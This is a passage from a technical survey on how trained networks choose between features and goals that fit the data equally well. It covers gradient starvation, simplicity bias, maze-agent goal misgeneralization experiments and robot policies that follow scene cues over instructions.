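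They found the same pattern in images. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, learned to label pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. It relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when that shape was less predictive. In photographs of birds against land or water, the researchers made the background less available by shrinking it or removing its colour. This made the network more accurate at identifying birds when the background was misleading. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, also relied too much on backgrounds.

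Their theory shows the same direction of bias in two-layer networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. If two features are equally predictive, such a network relies more on the more available one. The proof uses several approximations, and the effect first appears in a ninth derivative, so the proof establishes the direction of the bias but reveals little about its strength.

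For the kitchen robot, this suggests that wall colour, which fills much of the camera image, has an advantage over a small visual cue such as a coloured tag on the cup. It doesn't show whether wall colour would have an advantage over a spoken word, since pixels and words have no common unit of size. Availability is also hard to measure separately from the training data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a feature's measured availability rose as its correlation with the label rose. When the data contained several shortcuts, the measure also failed to detect one that the network learned later than the others.

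### Gradient starvation

In the two-feature case, both features ended up with some weight, but a network trained as a classifier may barely learn the slower one. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, after finding that frequent features slowed the learning of rarer ones.

The cause is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Under this loss, each example's gradient with respect to the model's output is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives to the right answer. With two possible answers, an untrained model starts near $p = 0.5$. Once an easy feature has raised $p$ to 0.99, the gradient is a fiftieth of what it was, which leaves very little for features the network has not yet learned. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for two coupled features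 in networks wide enough to behave almost linearly in their weights. In that setting, strengthening the stronger feature lowers the trained network's response to the weaker one.

Their best-known experiment trained a network to tell low handwritten digits from high ones, with each digit coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one part of the training data and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Ordinary training reached 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test. The researchers then replaced the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs, which keeps $p$ from approaching 1 so quickly. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The new network still used colour when no other feature was available, but it had also learned the shapes. This supports the proposed mechanism, although the researchers tuned the penalty on the test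 data.

The experiment is weaker evidence about bindings that fit equally well. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so predicting from shape could be right at most 75% of the time in training, and colour predicted the labels better. A test on photographs of celebrities comes closer to an equal fit. The task was to recognize hair colour, which correlated with gender, and only 1,387 of about 162,000 training images showed blond men. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy overall but 40.4% on the worst group. The data included examples that separated hair colour from gender, but too few to change what the network relied on.

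Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Once a network gets every move right by following the arrows, the positions provide almost no further signal for learning chess. Similarly, a robot that already chooses correctly by wall colour might never learn to distinguish the two words. Its builder would then have to teach it the words, because the robot would have no word rule to strengthen.

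### Random weights and simple functions

Another explanation starts from the untrained network. Many settings of the weights produce the same input-output function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this by sampling ten billion random settings of a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Some functions came up repeatedly, and all of those were simple. If all $2^{128}$ possible functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-39}$, and the sample would almost certainly contain no repeats. A curve fitted to the frequencies implies that the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude.

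The paper explains this with a bound from information theory:

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f) + b}$$

Here $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights produce the function $f$, $\tilde{K}(f)$ estimates the length of its shortest description, and $a$ and $b$ do not depend on $f$. To extend this to trained weights, the paper assumes that training samples almost uniformly from the weight settings that fit the data. If two bindings $f$ and $g$ both fit, the odds of training producing $f$ rather than $g$ are then $P(f)/P(g)$.

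The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* applies the idea to agents. It suggests, as a guess, that a simpler goal fixes fewer of the network's weights and so occupies a larger volume of the space that training searches, and it proposes experiments to test this. A commenter replied that the order in which a network learns things may matter more, an explanation closer to gradient starvation.

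Early studies could not change the strength of the bias much, so they could not show that it caused good performance. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) weakened the bias by using a different type of unit and drawing the starting weights from a wider range. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the rest. Those with the weaker bias did much worse when the true function was simple. The researchers also predicted how complex the learned functions would be, using only how often each function appears under random weights and how well it fits the data. The predictions matched the main trends across a thousand training runs.

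This is good evidence about the overall complexity of what training finds, but much weaker evidence about which of two simple rules it picks. Runs from different starting weights still ended at many different functions. In the kitchen example, suppose a fully connected network receives word, walls and light as three inputs, and its first-layer weights are all drawn from the same distribution. Swapping two inputs changes none of the probabilities, so the word rule and the wall rule are equally likely. A real robot receives pixels and text, which breaks the symmetry, but then nobody can calculate the probabilities by sampling random networks.

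### Measuring simplicity before training

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a measure that does work on images. They model training as a search for the predictor $p$ with the lowest total cost in bits,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the cost of describing the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average extra cost per example of its imperfect predictions.

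If two bindings fit the data equally well, $D$ is the same for both, and $L$ alone decides. Collecting more data of the same kind then changes nothing. If the wall rule sometimes fails and the word rule never does, the word rule becomes cheaper once

$$N > \frac{L_{\text{word}} - L_{\text{wall}}}{D_{\text{wall}}}.$$

Suppose the word rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the wall rule. If 5% of episodes in each kitchen use the less common instruction, predicting from the walls adds about 0.29 bits per episode, and the switch to the word rule comes after roughly 3,500 episodes. If only 1% do, the switch comes after about 12,400 episodes.

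To estimate $L$ for one feature, the researchers shuffle all the other features so that only this one predicts the label, then train a network on the result. They add up the network's excess loss on new examples until it has learned the feature. By this definition, a feature is simple if the network needs few examples to learn it. In their tests, the digit's shape, its colour and a small watermark could all help predict the label. The training-set size at which networks switched from one feature to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted size, although the networks switched gradually while the theory predicts a sudden jump. More data was not always better, because large training sets moved the networks from shapes to watermarks when watermarks predicted the label better.

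These networks all started from random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining makes complex features easier to learn, but they did not test this.

### Whether simplicity predicts the choice

The results of Mingard and colleagues and Marty and colleagues are the best evidence for forecasting by simplicity, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, show a similar tendency. In *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025), transformers trained on tasks of varying complexity consistently picked the simplest hypothesis that explained the examples in their input. This bias can be too strong. In *Trapped by simplicity* (2026), it kept transformers from learning the true function on some tasks with noisy inputs, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did not get stuck in the same way. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) compares transformers with simpler networks and reports consistent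 results on noise.

One objection is that a rule is simple only relative to a particular network and encoding. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. One accepts any string with equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and the other also requires them to be properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, but they disagreed on strings that had equal numbers of each but were not properly nested. One-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, and two-layer networks learned it more often than three-layer ones. Weight decay, which penalizes large weights and should favour simplicity, made the nesting rule more common in two-layer networks and the counting rule more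 common in the others. Networks trained with identical settings but different random seeds could also learn different rules.

Some one-layer networks classified the conflicting strings by the first symbol alone, even though that rule gets half of the negative training examples wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned this rule early and later suppressed it, but only on inputs like those in training. If they are right, a list of the bindings that fit the training data can leave out the one that a network uses on other inputs.

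*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) changed which part of the input a network used without changing the training data. Each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and either one was enough to predict the label. A network with ReLU units used only the digit, and its accuracy was at chance when only the photograph was informative. Other types of unit, tuned for this purpose, shifted the network towards either part. Even then, long training led it back mostly to the simpler features. The tuning also needed validation images in which only one part predicted the label, so a builder using this method would still have to collect disambiguating data.

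The other objection is that chance affects the outcome even when the network and data stay the same. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seed. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test images but 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Pretraining did not remove this variation. Among 30 classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained network, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

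Their language experiment is closer to a choice between bindings. They pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to score how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the task. They then checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected how much a model relied on gender.

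The simplicity view predicts how often training finds each function, so variation between seeds does not refute it. The view would be in doubt if someone measured the complexity of each binding before training and most runs then ended at the more complex one. Sceptics should accept it if a single measure, fixed before training, predicted the share of runs that end at each binding across different encodings, architectures and pretrained models. Marty and colleagues have made successful predictions of this kind for small image classifiers. The question is still open for large pretrained models, so a builder should treat simplicity only as a reason to expect one binding more often than another.

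### A forecasting checklist

For each pair of bindings that the data leaves open, a builder can ask five questions about the cues they use.

- Which cue is larger? Compare the share of the image each one covers, or the numerical range of each input. This has the most direct experimental support, but only for cues of the same type.
- Which cue is denser? A cue that appears in nearly every example, or many times within one input, gets more chances to reduce the loss before its rival does. Gradient starvation then makes the lead hard to reverse.
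- Which cue comes earlier in the input? The evidence here is weak. Li and colleagues' networks that went by the first symbol are suggestive, but that symbol was also informative in training, so its position may not have been the reason.
- Which cue does the pretrained model already represent? One way to check is to freeze the model, train a small classifier on its internal activations for each cue, and see which needs fewer examples. *An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) found that frozen pretrained layers helped more when the old and new tasks were more closely related. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that fine-tuning can add a new feature while keeping the useful old ones, and that the amount of data needed does not depend on how many old ones there are. Both results make an already represented cue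 look cheap to use, though neither set two cues against each other.
- Which cue did an earlier training stage teach? The two-feature case shows that starting weights can decide the outcome, and an earlier stage sets the starting weights for the next one. Experiments with maze agents test the effect of training order more directly.

If the answers all favour the incidental feature, the builder should expect the wrong binding and change the data before training. If they are mixed, it's worth training several copies with different seeds, but a handful of runs can be misleading. If each run has a 20% chance of learning the wall rule, there is about a 33% chance that none of five runs will learn it. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

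## What experiments with maze agents show about the selection

Maze agents take little compute to train, so researchers can train hundreds of them and observe how often training settles on each of several goals that fit the data equally well. Most of the experiments below are simpler than the kitchen example because the agent gets no instruction. It learns to reach one kind of object, such as a yellow line, and then faces two new objects that each share one property with the original. This is a case of goal aliasing, since "reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" required the same behaviour throughout training.

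### A yellow gem or a red line

In the original version, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes that each had a yellow diagonal line in a random place, and rewarded it for reaching the line. They then tested it in mazes that had a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner, but it went for the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the only way to the gem led through the red line. They concluded that the agent had generalized by colour rather than by shape.

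Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the cause and first found a flaw in the test. Each image is shrunk from 512 to 64 pixels a side before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, shrinking erased lines about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time, so the agent often chose the gem when no red line was visible.

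They built a simpler version with objects in pure colours that survive the shrinking. Its mazes are five cells wide and have no dead ends, so the agent can always reach either object without crossing the other. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than a thousand. Each condition had at least 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. Every agent then ran through the same 1,000 new mazes.

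Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured preference as the share of test mazes in which the agent reached a given object first. An agent that heads for only one object will still sometimes step on the other by accident. To see how often, they paired the yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time. They therefore counted 80% as a full preference. They measured capability as the average number of steps the agent took to reach either object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random.

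Most agents again strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several equally capable agents had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents now went for the line, while others still went for the gem. These agents had all trained on the same task, so a tendency for training to favour colour over shape can't fully explain the results.

### How the colour channels decided it

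A digital image stores each pixel as separate amounts of red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. Against a black background, the two channels that matter look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible |
| Yellow gem | visible | visible |
| Red line | visible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible |

An agent can find the yellow line using either the red or the green colour channel, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that uses the green channel can't see a red line on black, so it goes to the yellow gem. A green line and a yellow gem look equally bright to it, so it goes to the line, which has the right shape. The same agent would therefore appear to go by colour in the first test and by shape in the second. An agent that uses the red channel would do the reverse.

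This account does not explain why nearly all the agents favoured the gem when the lines were red but were divided when the lines were green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute the difference to the mazes' textured backgrounds, whose colours are unevenly spread across the three colour channels. When they trained new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for red and green lines were much more alike.

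The researchers also tested the account more directly. When agents trained on black backgrounds chose between a red line and a green line, they split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. If channels explain the original result, the agents that most prefer green lines to red ones should also most prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the choice between red and green accounted for 56% of the variance in the choice between gem and line, a weaker fit than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well.

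Another experiment contradicted the account. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where the line is visible only in the red channel. If the account were right, all of these agents would choose a yellow line over a red gem, because the two objects are equally bright in the red channel and only the line has the right shape. Instead, about half chose the line and half chose the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this.

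### Rare outcomes from the seed alone

To look for unusual agents, the researchers trained 512 on a white line, which is visible in all three channels, and tested each on 11 pairs of objects. Exactly one agent was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were in a single pure colour. The researchers found these cases by searching for extremes, but they are not measurement noise, because with 1,000 mazes per test the standard error of a preference is at most 1.6 percentage points.

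Such agents are very hard to find by retraining. The fourteen runs that are enough to find a one-in-five outcome have less than a 3% chance of revealing one that occurs in one run out of 512. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 1,500 runs. A builder who has one trained agent has to test that agent, because the behaviour of other agents trained the same way can't rule out that this one behaves differently.

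Dorn and colleagues, whose agents pursued a mixture of goals, also looked at variation within an agent. Theirs is the only one of these experiments with an explicit input for the goal. They propose implicit conditioning on subtle features of the environment, but only as an attempted explanation, and it succeeded at best partly, since much of the agents' behaviour remained inexplicable to them. The paper appeared at a 2023 NeurIPS workshop, *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, which limited accepted reports to four pages. It is reasonable evidence that mixtures occur, but weak evidence about what determines them.

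### Preferences after one or two stages of training

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, varied the training task instead of the seed. Their agents moved through mazes of eight by eight cells to reach an object with one of three colours (black, red or blue) and one of four shapes (cross, diamond, plus or ring). Twelve agents trained on a single object each. Copies of these agents then trained on a second object, which gave 96 more. Adding training mazes with a worthless second object, or distractor, brought the total to 298 agents. (The paper gives 190 as the number of distinct training pipelines, but since $108 + 190 = 298$ and each agent had one seed, 190 is probably the number added.)

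For the tests, Brown and Young added a fourth colour and two more shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent faced each pair in 100 mazes, and the researchers recorded which object it reached first, if any.

Nothing in training required the choices to be consistent, so an agent might have preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, as chess ratings do for players. In this model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

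$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, not counting near-ties. Each agent therefore had something close to a fixed ranking, even over objects it had never seen before. Predicting an agent's choices from its other choices, as here, is easier than predicting them from its training.

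Shape generally influenced the scores more than colour did, but there were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red things, while the agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. The cross had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest.

Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and only weakly taught it to value the new one. For example, an agent that already pursued red objects of another shape before training on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Brown and Young liken this to gradient starvation.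 Psychologists call a similar effect in animals blocking. A rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone later added to the light.

### Predicting preferences from the training history

Brown and Young's method for predicting these preferences, *latent policy gradients*, replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers and simulates training on those. Describe each object by a vector $\phi$ with ten entries, one for each of the four colours and six shapes. The entries for the object's own colour and shape are 1 and the others are 0. If $w$ is the vector of ten numbers that training changes, the value of an object is

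$$v = \phi \cdot S w.$$

The matrix $S$ is the same for all agents. It determines how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. In a maze with only the goal object, the simulated agent reaches it with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. Training increases

$$J = p + \tau h(p), \qquad h(p) = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

The first term rewards reaching the goal. The second is the entropy of the outcome, which is highest when $p$ is one half, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable. The constant $\tau$ sets the strength of the entropy term.

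The chain rule gives the gradient in three factors. Since $(1-p)/p = e^{-v}$, the derivative of $J$ with respect to $p$ is $1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 1 - \tau v$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $v$ is $p(1-p)$, and the gradient of $v$ with respect to $w$ is $S^T\phi$. Multiplying them gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau v)\, p(1-p)\, S^T\phi.$$

Every update is therefore along the same line, $S^T\phi$, and the updates stop when $v = 1/\tau$. If training starts at $w_0$ and runs to convergence, it must end at $w_0 + \alpha S^T\phi$ for some number $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha$ so that the goal's value is $1/\tau$ gives

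$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^T\phi \rVert^2}\, S^T\phi.$$

Under the projection formula, training moves $w$ by the shortest route to the plane on which the goal has value $1/\tau$. A second stage starts from that point and projects $w$ onto the plane for the new goal. This moves $w$ no farther than the new goal requires, which is why much of the first stage's effect on $w$ remains.

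The formula also gives the effect on any other object $\phi'$. Write $K = SS^T$ and let $v_0$ be the goal's value before training. The value of $\phi'$ then changes by

$$\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - v_0\right) \frac{\phi' \cdot K \phi}{\phi \cdot K \phi}.$$

The diagonal entries of $K$ act as learning rates for the features, like the squared feature sizes in the earlier two-feature calculation. The other entries describe how learning one feature affects another.

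### A worked case

Brown and Young's fitted value of $\tau$ is 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.43. The fitted entries of $K$ for three of the features are:

| | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.414 | 0.352 |
| Cross | −0.414 | 8.882 | −0.792 |
| Diamond | 0.352 | −0.792 | 3.500 |

Suppose all values start at zero and the agent trains on a red cross. The denominator is $4.516 + 8.882 - 2(0.414) = 12.570$. Red gets $(4.516 - 0.414)/12.570$, or 33%, of the 1.43, and cross gets the other 67%. Red ends at 0.47 and cross at 0.97.

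Now suppose the agent trains on a red diamond first. The same calculation gives 0.80 for red, 0.63 for diamond and, because of the negative entries, −0.20 for cross. A red cross is therefore worth 0.60 before the agent has trained on one, so the second stage has to add only 0.83. It splits this between red and cross in the same proportions as before, which brings red to 1.07 and cross to 0.36.

| Value after training | Red cross only | Red diamond, then red cross |
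|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.60 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Red plus | 0.42 | 1.29 |

The last two rows include small spillovers onto blue and plus. Both agents value the red cross at 1.43, so they do equally well on their final training task. But in a maze with a blue cross and a red plus, the model predicts that the first agent picks the blue cross 62% of the time and the second picks the red plus 73% of the time, counting only episodes in which they reach one of the two. The fitted model starts each of the ten numbers at −0.372 instead of zero, which changes these percentages to 83% and 85%.

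The case also suggests that a builder who wants the second stage to teach the agent about crosses should not use red ones, because red already supplies part of the target value.

A distractor changes the direction of the updates by adding a term to the gradient that lowers the value of the distractor's features. If the goal is a red cross and the distractor is a red ring, this term partly cancels the one that raises the value of red, so more of the learning goes to the cross shape.

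### How well the predictions hold up

Brown and Young measured the gap between predicted and observed choices by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. Their model, with 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, had a divergence of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing that every outcome is equally likely. When they held out a quarter of the training pipelines, the divergence rose only to 0.153, so the model was not simply memorizing agents. When they fitted the model to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two, the divergence was 0.185, compared with 0.378 for guessing.

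A version of the model given only the final stage did much worse on the full data, at 0.204. A version given both stages but not their order scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. For forecasting, what the earlier stage rewarded clearly matters, but its position in the sequence explains little of the overall variation. Brown and Young did find strong order effects when the two goals shared a feature, and they suspect that their model doesn't fully capture these effects.

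### Why the studies disagree about colour and shape

Ramanauskas and Şimşek traced most of the apparent choice between gem and line to colour channels, while Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Brown and Young link their result to earlier findings that convolutional networks, a type of image network, tend to classify objects by shape. That can't be the whole explanation, because the agents in the yellow-line experiments also used convolutional networks.

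The encoding is a more likely cause. On a black background, a red line disappears from the green channel, so a change of colour can hide the object. Brown and Young's mazes have black walls and some black goal objects, so the open floor must be lighter than black. If it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. An agent that used this channel would pursue crosses of either colour and seem to choose its goal by shape. Both results would then come from the agent's arbitrary choice of channel, and only the background would differ. Neither study tested this, but retraining one set of agents with the floor colour inverted would be an easy way to check.

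The particular objects also matter. In Brown and Young's fitted matrix, the diagonal entry for red is larger than the one for diamond but about half the one for cross. Anyone who tested only red diamonds would have concluded that colour outweighs shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used one pair of shapes, a line and a gem, so their results may also depend on that pair.

The networks also differed, with Ramanauskas and Şimşek using IMPALA and Brown and Young using NatureCNN, an older design with three convolutional layers. Since the encoding, the objects and the network all changed together, nobody can say how much the network contributed.

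Brown and Young also trained only one agent per pipeline. They argue that the many permutations of colours and shapes serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds. This is reasonable for averages, such as the claim that shape outweighs colour overall, but less convincing for single comparisons, such as that between the red-cross agent and the red-diamond agent, because agents in the yellow-line experiments had opposite preferences after identical training. Seed variation may also explain part of the gap between their model's predictions and the observed choices, and no model based on training history alone could predict that variation.

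Builders cannot safely rely on a general rule that networks favour colour, or that they favour shape. It is better to check which features of the goal survive in the input the network receives, after any shrinking and channel by channel.

### One goal or a mixture of pulls

Many of the maze agents are better described as going to the object with the strongest total attraction, where several features can each add to that total. The word "binding" suggests a cleaner rule, such as "go to crosses".

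Brown and Young's results support this description. Giving each agent a separate score for every object reduced the KL divergence to 0.092, from 0.368 for guessing. Giving each agent a value for each colour and each shape, and adding the two to score an object, reduced it to 0.125. Addition therefore achieved 88% of the improvement that separate scores did. The rest presumably reflects preferences for particular combinations of colour and shape, which addition can't express.

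An agent can also keep following a cue that no longer fits the training data. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agents learned to go to the corner. When the researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

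Two forum posts report on the internals of similar networks. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* reports that some parts of a network push towards the cheese at some times and towards the corner at others, and that the mouse goes wherever the total push is larger. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* describes an agent in a cross-shaped maze with a different target in each arm. Adding the same constant to every activation in one layer changed which target the agent pursued. These are informal studies of individual networks, but they suggest that the pulls can correspond to something inside the network as well as being a convenient way to summarize behaviour.

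The main objection is that an agent with a single goal can also split its choices evenly between two objects. In random mazes, an agent that pursues "the nearest bright thing" will reach each of two bright objects about half the time. An even split also doesn't show that the agent chooses at random, since it might always make the same choice in the same maze. A builder can test for randomness by repeating each maze several times, and can test the effect of distance by moving the objects so that each is sometimes the nearer one. If the choice depends on distance, a single broad goal explains it. If it depends on some other detail of the maze, the agent has the kind of implicit conditioning that Dorn and colleagues proposed.

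The mixture is the safer assumption for forecasting because it includes the clean rule as the case in which one pull is much stronger than the rest. If the kitchen robot learned a mixture, it may respond to a request for the cup in the blue kitchen by sometimes bringing the cup and sometimes the plate, depending on where the objects are or how much blue is in view. A single trial in that kitchen would then reveal little about what the robot learned.

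## Robots and simulated agents that take the goal from the wrong cue

Robots that learn from demonstrations face the kitchen problem almost unchanged because of how people collect the demonstrations. An operator typically sets up a scene, performs one task in it many times, and moves on to another scene. *LangForce* points out that a cabinet in view then almost always goes with "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The scenes may look very different, but each comes with only one task, so the picture predicts the instruction.

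### What a robot can learn without instructions

The RoboCasa comparison was the first of three experiments in which the *LangForce* researchers masked every instruction during training. The second used LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks routinely used to compare vision-language-action models. In three of LIBERO's suites, each scene is paired with one task. In the fourth, LIBERO-Goal, the objects and their layout stay the same, and only the instruction indicates which of ten tasks to do.

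| Benchmark | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

A robot that can do all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks but cannot tell which one the user wants would succeed about 10% of the time by picking at random, which is close to the observed 9.8%.

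The model trained with instructions must therefore have used the words in this one scene, whatever it did in the others.

A third experiment used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of real demonstrations from more varied scenes. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them, which the paper calls comparable, though the first is more than 60% higher. The model without instructions almost never succeeded in SimplerEnv, whose simulated scenes look different from the training ones. The paper treats this as its key evidence that robots infer the task from the image instead of the instruction. The result does show that a link from scenery to task fails when the scenery changes. But the same architecture, trained on the same collections with instructions, succeeded in 55.2% of SimplerEnv trials, so that model had evidently learned something from the words.

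### Asking for a different task in a familiar scene

Training without instructions shows what a robot could get away with. LIBERO-CF, the benchmark from *When Vision Overrides Language*, shows what finished robots actually do. It is a cue-conflict test, since the words point to one task and a familiar LIBERO scene to another. It has 50 tasks in four suites:

- CF-Spatial (15 tasks) asks for objects that were only part of the background in training.
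- CF-Object (10 tasks) asks for a different object from the usual one.
- CF-Long (10 tasks) has several steps and new targets.
- CF-OOD (15 tasks) asks for objects that never appeared in the robot's fine-tuning data.

The researchers ran 50 trials per task and recorded whether the gripper touched the relevant object and whether the robot completed the task. They scored each trial against the instruction ("faithful") and again against the task from training ("biased"). A robot can touch both objects in one trial, so the two rates can add up to more than 100%. The averages over the four suites were:

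| Model | Touched the instructed object | Touched the training object | Completed the instructed task | Completed the training task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 83.6% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 28.8% | 63.0% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 65.6% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 56.1% | 13.8% | 39.3% |

The last column shows that the robots carried out the wrong task competently, so they had not simply lost their abilities in these scenes. The low rates for the instructed task are harder to interpret. π0.5 touched the instructed object more than twice as often as it completed the task, and some of that gap is probably due to lack of skill, since the fine-tuning data contained few or no demonstrations of these tasks.

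The averages also hide large differences between tests of the same model. On CF-Long, X-VLA completed the instructed task in 47.6% of trials and the training task in 9.1%. On CF-Object, it never completed the instructed task but completed the training task in 50.2% of trials. A builder who tested X-VLA only on long tasks would have concluded that it mostly follows instructions.

The researchers also mapped where π0.5 closed its gripper over 50 trials. When the robot was given the training instruction, its grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a different instruction, they were spread over both the training object and the instructed one, and with no instruction, most were around the training object again. This looks more like the competing influences seen in the maze agents than like a robot ignoring language.

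If the training object draws the robots away from the instructed one, they should do better without it. The researchers removed it from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same instructions. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, the robots touched the instructed object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%, and completed the task in 40.0%, up from 20.0%. About half of the successes without the training object therefore came from ability that its presence had masked. But removing any object also makes a scene less cluttered, which could account for part of the gain. Removing a different object would show how much.

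Even then, the robots failed in 60% of trials. OpenVLA-OFT still touched the right object only 31.9% of the time, so its bias toward the training object can't be its only problem.

### The same imbalance with different results

The researchers repeated the test with a real robot arm controlled by π0.5. In most scenes, they recorded 20 demonstrations of a main task and one demonstration of each of two alternative tasks. A policy that ignored the words and always did the main task would have been right in 20 of the 22 training episodes for each of these scenes.

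In a scene with three drink cans, the main task was to pick up the Coke. When asked for the Sprite, the arm went for it in all ten trials, and when asked for the Fanta, in nine. In another scene, with three identical white cups, the main task was to pick up the middle one. The arm took the middle one in eight of ten trials when asked for the left cup, and in seven when asked for the right.

The imbalance in the demonstrations was the same in both scenes, so it can't explain the difference. Pretraining is a plausible reason, because the underlying model may already have connected the word "Sprite" with the look of the can, whereas the left and right cups differ only in position. Ten trials per instruction are enough to reveal a gap this large, but they don't establish its cause.

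The arm failed in other ways on longer instructions. It had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray. It often added the banana when asked for only the apple, and often began with the apple when asked for the banana first. The incidental cue here was the robot's own progress through a familiar sequence.

### Why models differ when the instruction is missing

A cheaper test is to take a robot trained with instructions and simply withhold them. All three models in this test score above 94% on average on the standard LIBERO suites, but they differ widely without instructions:

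| Model | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% | 51.7% |

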